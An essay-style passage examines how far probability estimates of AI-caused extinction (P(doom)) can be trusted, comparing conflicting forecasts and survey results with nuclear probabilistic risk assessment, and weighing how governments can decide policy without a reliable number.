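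Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. A proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the average, 0.505%. That is about half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one, but the rule hasn't inflated her forecast, because the average is the correct probability given what she believes. The rule can't penalize her for wrongly reporting 0%, though, because nobody would be left to score the forecast.

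### Group estimates that conflict

Forecasts that combine many people's estimates also conflict, so they don't give policymakers a number to rely on. In 2025, the combined forecast on one Metaculus question was a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100. Forecasts on another series of Metaculus questions implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% by then.

A collapse that large could leave survivors, so both forecasts could be right, but only if about one such collapse in forty ended in extinction by 2100. Metaculus also published its own version of the second forecast, at 3.7%. Answers to a further set of questions put existential risk from AGI between 9% and 50%, depending on when AGI arrived. "Existential" can include a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, so differing definitions may explain some of the gap.

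The 2023 AI Impacts survey has a contradiction that definitions can't explain. It asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet the researchers' combined answers gave it a higher probability. Combining the answers of a large group can remove individual mistakes, but it didn't remove this one.

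### A new kind of reactor

Engineers also estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened. Matthew Denman, in *Nuclear News* (2021), describes their method, probabilistic risk assessment, as a systematic way to work out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, explains that analysts do this by studying the sequences of events that could lead to the disaster.

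Suppose a new type of reactor will lose its normal cooling about once every ten years. It has two backup pumps, and in tests each fails to start 1% of the time. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing all cooling in a given year is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

Now suppose 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood. The chance rises to about one in 17,000. The analysts may also have missed a fault in the design. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that such a fault exists and would destroy the reactor with a probability of 1% a year, that adds another one in 100,000, as much as the whole original estimate.

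Engineers can therefore be far too confident even when they have tested every part. Devanney, a critic of the method, quotes Herbert Kouts, who ran reactor safety at the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1974 Kouts estimated that a given reactor would have a major catastrophe once every one billion to ten billion years. Even at the higher rate, four hundred reactors would average one catastrophe every 2.5 million years, so nobody could have checked his estimate against experience.

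| Support for the estimate | New reactor | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A definite design to analyse | Yes | No, since the systems in question don't exist yet |
| Measured failure rates for the parts | Yes, for pumps and valves | Only for some behaviour of current models |
| Tested theory of how failures lead to disaster | Largely | No |
| Record of the disaster itself | No | No |
| Sound way to count failures nobody has thought of | No | No |

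A forecaster can also split AI catastrophe into steps, such as companies building a very powerful AI, the AI pursuing harmful goals, and people failing to stop it. But she would have to guess the probability of each step. If she uses five steps and gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, her estimate is about 3%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. Her estimate looks like an engineer's because she multiplied probabilities, but nobody has tested those probabilities.

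The lack of a record of the final disaster doesn't by itself disqualify an estimate, as the reactor example shows. Otherwise, regulators would have to ignore every safety calculation for a new design. They can place some trust in such a calculation because other engineers can test the pumps, question the assumption that the pumps fail independently and look for accident sequences it left out. AI estimates would deserve more trust if outsiders could test more of their parts this way. That may be hard where the outcome depends on human decisions. Hellman sees promise in applying the engineers' method to nuclear deterrence, but says the approach faces significant challenges and needs much more research.

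### Inaccurate, untested or worthless

Critics of P(doom) estimates often conflate three claims: that the estimates are inaccurate, that nobody knows how accurate they are, and that they should carry no weight.

The best evidence that AI-risk estimates are inaccurate is how widely they differ. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* says that AI researchers' estimates run from 0% to 99%, and compares the researchers to a roomful of cardiologists who see the same scans and disagree just as widely about a patient's risk of heart failure. When people with much the same evidence give such different numbers, many of them must be far from what that evidence supports. But the disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, or whether the typical estimate is too high or too low.

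Narayanan and Kapoor's premises mainly support the second claim. Without past cases, a tested theory or relevant scores, an outsider can't tell how accurate an estimate is, whether it is 10% or one in a million.

Some critics of AI-risk forecasts still treat the superforecasters' estimates as more credible than others. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who writes that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless", but also that the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth. If everyone is clueless, she has no grounds for preferring the low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly inconsistent. They say that if anyone's estimates deserve trust, it is the superforecasters', because of their record on other subjects, but they also argue that such skill doesn't carry over to AI extinction.

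A forecast can be useful for policy even if its accuracy is hard to estimate. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that beyond about five years, this difficulty makes forecasts almost useless for policy. But an untested smoke alarm is reason enough to check the kitchen, though not to jump out of the window. Similarly, how much weight an untested forecast deserves depends on how much effort and risk acting on it would involve.

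Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* accepts AI-risk probabilities as long as everyone treats them as degrees of confidence and not as odds like those of a lottery, but many readers won't treat them that way. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They would use that label only for someone whose number was about a thousand times lower. A probability conveys a belief more clearly than "unlikely" does, but listeners may still not know how to act on it.

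### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to use a probability may still be relying on one implicitly. Suppose a policy costs £1 billion and would cut the chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The policy is worth its cost if the catastrophe would otherwise have more than a 1% chance of happening, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower than that.

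Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the rest of the calculation is just as uncertain. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 restatement published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that limiting who can have powerful AI might make a catastrophe more likely, and that nobody knows how to quantify a loss of freedom. A government can reject a restriction on these grounds without assuming that the risk is low. But the claim that restrictions would backfire is also a forecast without a track record, and Hickman reasonably asks how much restrictions would increase the risk.

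A reader of the 2024 essay raised another problem, which would remain even if P(doom) were accurate. Suppose a forecaster says 1% because she expects governments to regulate AI strictly. A government that treats her 1% as a reason not to regulate has misunderstood it. To choose a policy, the government needs an estimate of the risk with the policy and another without it.

In a comment on AI Snake Oil, another reader, Aryeh Englander, agreed that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether uncertainty means they should also be helpful if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in a footnote to the essay. They say that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom, and that they would examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used those to justify restrictions. This is a defensible rule about who has to justify coercion,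 but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, and a government that followed it could still make a terrible mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 proposal comes closer to answering Englander. They recommend measures that should help whatever the risk turns out to be, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on AI risks, so people with very different values of P(doom) could support them all. But they also recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models, which anyone can download, while admitting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That makes sense only if the danger is small enough compared with the benefits, so here they too rely on an untested judgement of how likely it is. They add that governments should be ready to change course.

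*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs stronger justification the more it restricts people, especially when less restrictive defences are available. For biological attacks, it suggests better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

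They also accept calculations of expected costs and benefits for some catastrophes. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report by a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank. The report warned of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. For all eight billion people, that would be at most $16 billion a year. If preparation prevented half of 50 million deaths, it would cost $64,000 per life saved at a 1% annual chance of such a pandemic, and $640,000 at 0.1%. Many governments would pay either amount, so they could decide to prepare without knowing which probability is right. Halting AI development would cost vastly more, and whether it was worth it could depend on whether the risk was 0.01% or 10%.
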